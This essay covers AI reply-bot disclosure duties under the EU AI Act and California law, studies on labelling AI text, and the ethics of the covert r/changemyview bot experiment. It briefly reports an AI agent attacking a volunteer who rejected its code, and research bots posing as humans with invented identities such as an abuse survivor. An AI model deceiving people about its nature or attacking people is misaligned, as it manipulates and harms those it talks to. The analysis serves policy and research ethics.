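The EU AI Act's main duty for reply bots requires providers to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. The duty also covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. An operator who builds a reply bot on another company's model and runs it under the operator's own name will usually be a provider, but an administrator who merely leaves Meta AI switched on is not.

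The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list social network bots and coding agents among the systems covered. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. According to the guidelines, a bot must be clearly identified as AI by a person's first interaction with it. A line in the terms of service is not enough, and neither is a vague word like "assistant". The assistant that Symonds found in a Facebook group would therefore need a clearer notice than its name, "Damien Fix".

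An agent should also disclose the person it acts for. The agent that attacked Shambaugh disclosed that it was an AI but left its operator anonymous. The provider may be hard to identify when a hobbyist assembles an agent from free software. Open-source AI systems must comply with Article 50, but someone who publishes only a component, such as a model or a tool, has no duty under it.

Article 50 separately requires deployers, who use an AI system under their own authority, to label model-written text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, including local ones. This duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. For example, the county health department might use a model to draft a public reply about Mr Haddad's inspection. The reply needs no label if an employee checks the facts before posting it and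 the department takes editorial responsibility. Checking only the spelling doesn't count as review, and the exemption no longer applies if software changes the substance after the review.

Several kinds of reply fall outside these duties:

- **Replies from simple rules.** A bot like WikiTextBot is not an AI system under the Act. A bot that uses a trained classifier to choose among fixed messages is a less certain case.
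- **Drafts that people send.** If a neighbour reviews a model's draft and posts it as their own reply, the neighbour is the one talking to the group. An operator can't escape the duty just because a person could have stepped in.
- **Personal use.** People who use AI privately have no deployer duties, though the provider's duties remain.
- **Small private groups.** Text in a small, closed group is not published, so the labelling duty for public-interest text doesn't apply. A bot that talks to the members must still disclose itself.
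- **Scientific research.** Systems built and used only for research are exempt.

The research exemption could well cover a repeat of the r/changemyview experiment. In the guidelines' example, researchers testing whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human need not reveal which is which. Data protection law and research ethics would still apply, and the Zurich team's guesses about users' ethnicity and politics raise obvious questions under both. The exemption doesn't cover companies testing products on real people, so an operator who runs a randomised trial before launching a reply bot has to disclose the bot during the trial.

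Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller businesses, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that national authorities do most of the enforcement, while the Commission's AI Office handles AI built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X. People affected can also file complaints.

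A platform that only hosts other people's bots has no duty under Article 50, although the Commission encourages it to preserve their labels. X's and Reddit's own rules therefore still matter for the many small bots that a regulator will probably never examine.

### California's narrower law

California passed a bot disclosure law in 2018, and it took effect in July 2019. As enacted, it applies only when someone uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California and intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. They must also be doing so to deceive the person about the message's content in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot avoids liability. The law does not require platforms to find or label bots.

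If Mr Haddad ran for the town council, a rival who used a bot posing as a resident to spread the inspection story could break this law. The law wouldn't cover the same bot if the rival's only motive was a dislike of his baking. It defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person, so someone who mixes automated replies with their own could argue that it doesn't apply.

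| Case | EU's Article 50 | California's 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI answers in a Facebook group | Covered | Covered only if it conceals what it is to win a sale or a vote |
| Research bots pose as people, as on r/changemyview | Probably exempt if built only for research | Outside, as no sale or vote is involved |
| An agent attacks a volunteer who rejected its code | Covered, though the provider may be hard to identify | Outside |
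| A neighbour checks a model's draft and posts it | Outside | Outside, because a person posted it |

Neither law requires a reply to be true, fair or polite. Under the AI Act, meeting the transparency duties doesn't make a system's use or output lawful, so someone like Mr Haddad would have to rely on other law, such as defamation.

### What labels do to readers

A label on automated replies would have let members of r/changemyview decide whether to argue with a model at all. That is a good reason to require one, whatever effect it has on their opinions. The evidence on that effect is mixed.

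Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people consider it less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. A similar label on a bot's replies would protect some readers from its mistakes, but would also make them doubt its correct answers. Operators who label their bots honestly therefore lose some trust that they would keep by not disclosing them.

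In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a model-written argument about a policy. Telling them that AI had written it did not significantly reduce its effect on their views. One possible explanation for the difference from headlines is that readers have to take a headline on trust, while an argument gives them reasons they can assess. If so, a label might weaken an unexplained verdict on the café more than a detailed, plausible account of the failed inspection, even if both are wrong.

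The name on the label also matters, because naming Grok led Republicans and Democrats to react differently to its fact-checks. A generic label like "automated" might avoid that division, but it would leave out who runs the bot, which readers could reasonably want to know.

Partial labelling can also make unlabelled bots more convincing. Suppose a community has 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are bots. With no labels, an account chosen at random has a 10% chance of being a bot. If 90 of the bots carry labels, only 10 of the 910 unlabelled accounts are bots, or about 1.1%. Readers who trust unlabelled accounts will be right more often, but the operators of the ten unlabelled bots benefit from that trust. Communities that require labels therefore need to make some effort to find accounts that break the rule.

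Labelling a reply as automated changes little for the person it is about. Mr Haddad's customers may still stay away after reading a false claim from an account marked "automated", and an insult written by software is still an insult. A label would help him more if it also gave the operator's name and a way to get a reply corrected.

### Whether a test may be secret

The Zurich researchers had a serious argument for not labelling their bots. Someone who plans to manipulate a community with bots won't announce it, so an experiment with labelled bots can't measure how well undisclosed manipulation would work. People who know they are in a study may also argue more carefully. The researchers' draft reported that the bots' comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, which is worth knowing if it is right.

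The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the community's posts. That was safer, but it doesn't fully replace a field test because it can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind. The moderators' argument about consent was stronger. They also doubted the design, which used different models for different tasks. The false identities are another problem, since a reader who concedes to a supposed abuse survivor may be deferring to the person's experience rather than the argument.

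The moderators' broader concern was harm to the community itself. Members come to r/changemyview to argue with people, and a secret experiment gives them reason to suspect any persuasive stranger. A risk assessment that considers participants one at a time doesn't cover this harm. The moderators also feared that publishing the results would reward the intrusion and encourage more like it.

Research on live communities can continue despite this case. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, call the experiment unethical but defend research that is open about what it does. In one workable design, moderators and members would agree in advance to a month in which a model writes some of the comments. Members wouldn't know which ones until the researchers identified them afterwards. Newcomers would need to be told about the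 study when they arrived. Some members would grow suspicious and be harder to persuade, so the study might underestimate how persuasive a secret bot could be.

This would be harder to arrange for tests of counterspeech, like the one on X that used accounts made to look human. People who post hate are unlikely to sign up for a study of how to stop them, and a site like X has no moderators who can agree on a community's behalf. A researcher could reasonably argue that a single polite warning from an unlabelled account does little harm and might do some good. That doesn't justify making up a history of abuse or profiling someone's ethnicity and politics, which a test of a polite warning doesn't need.
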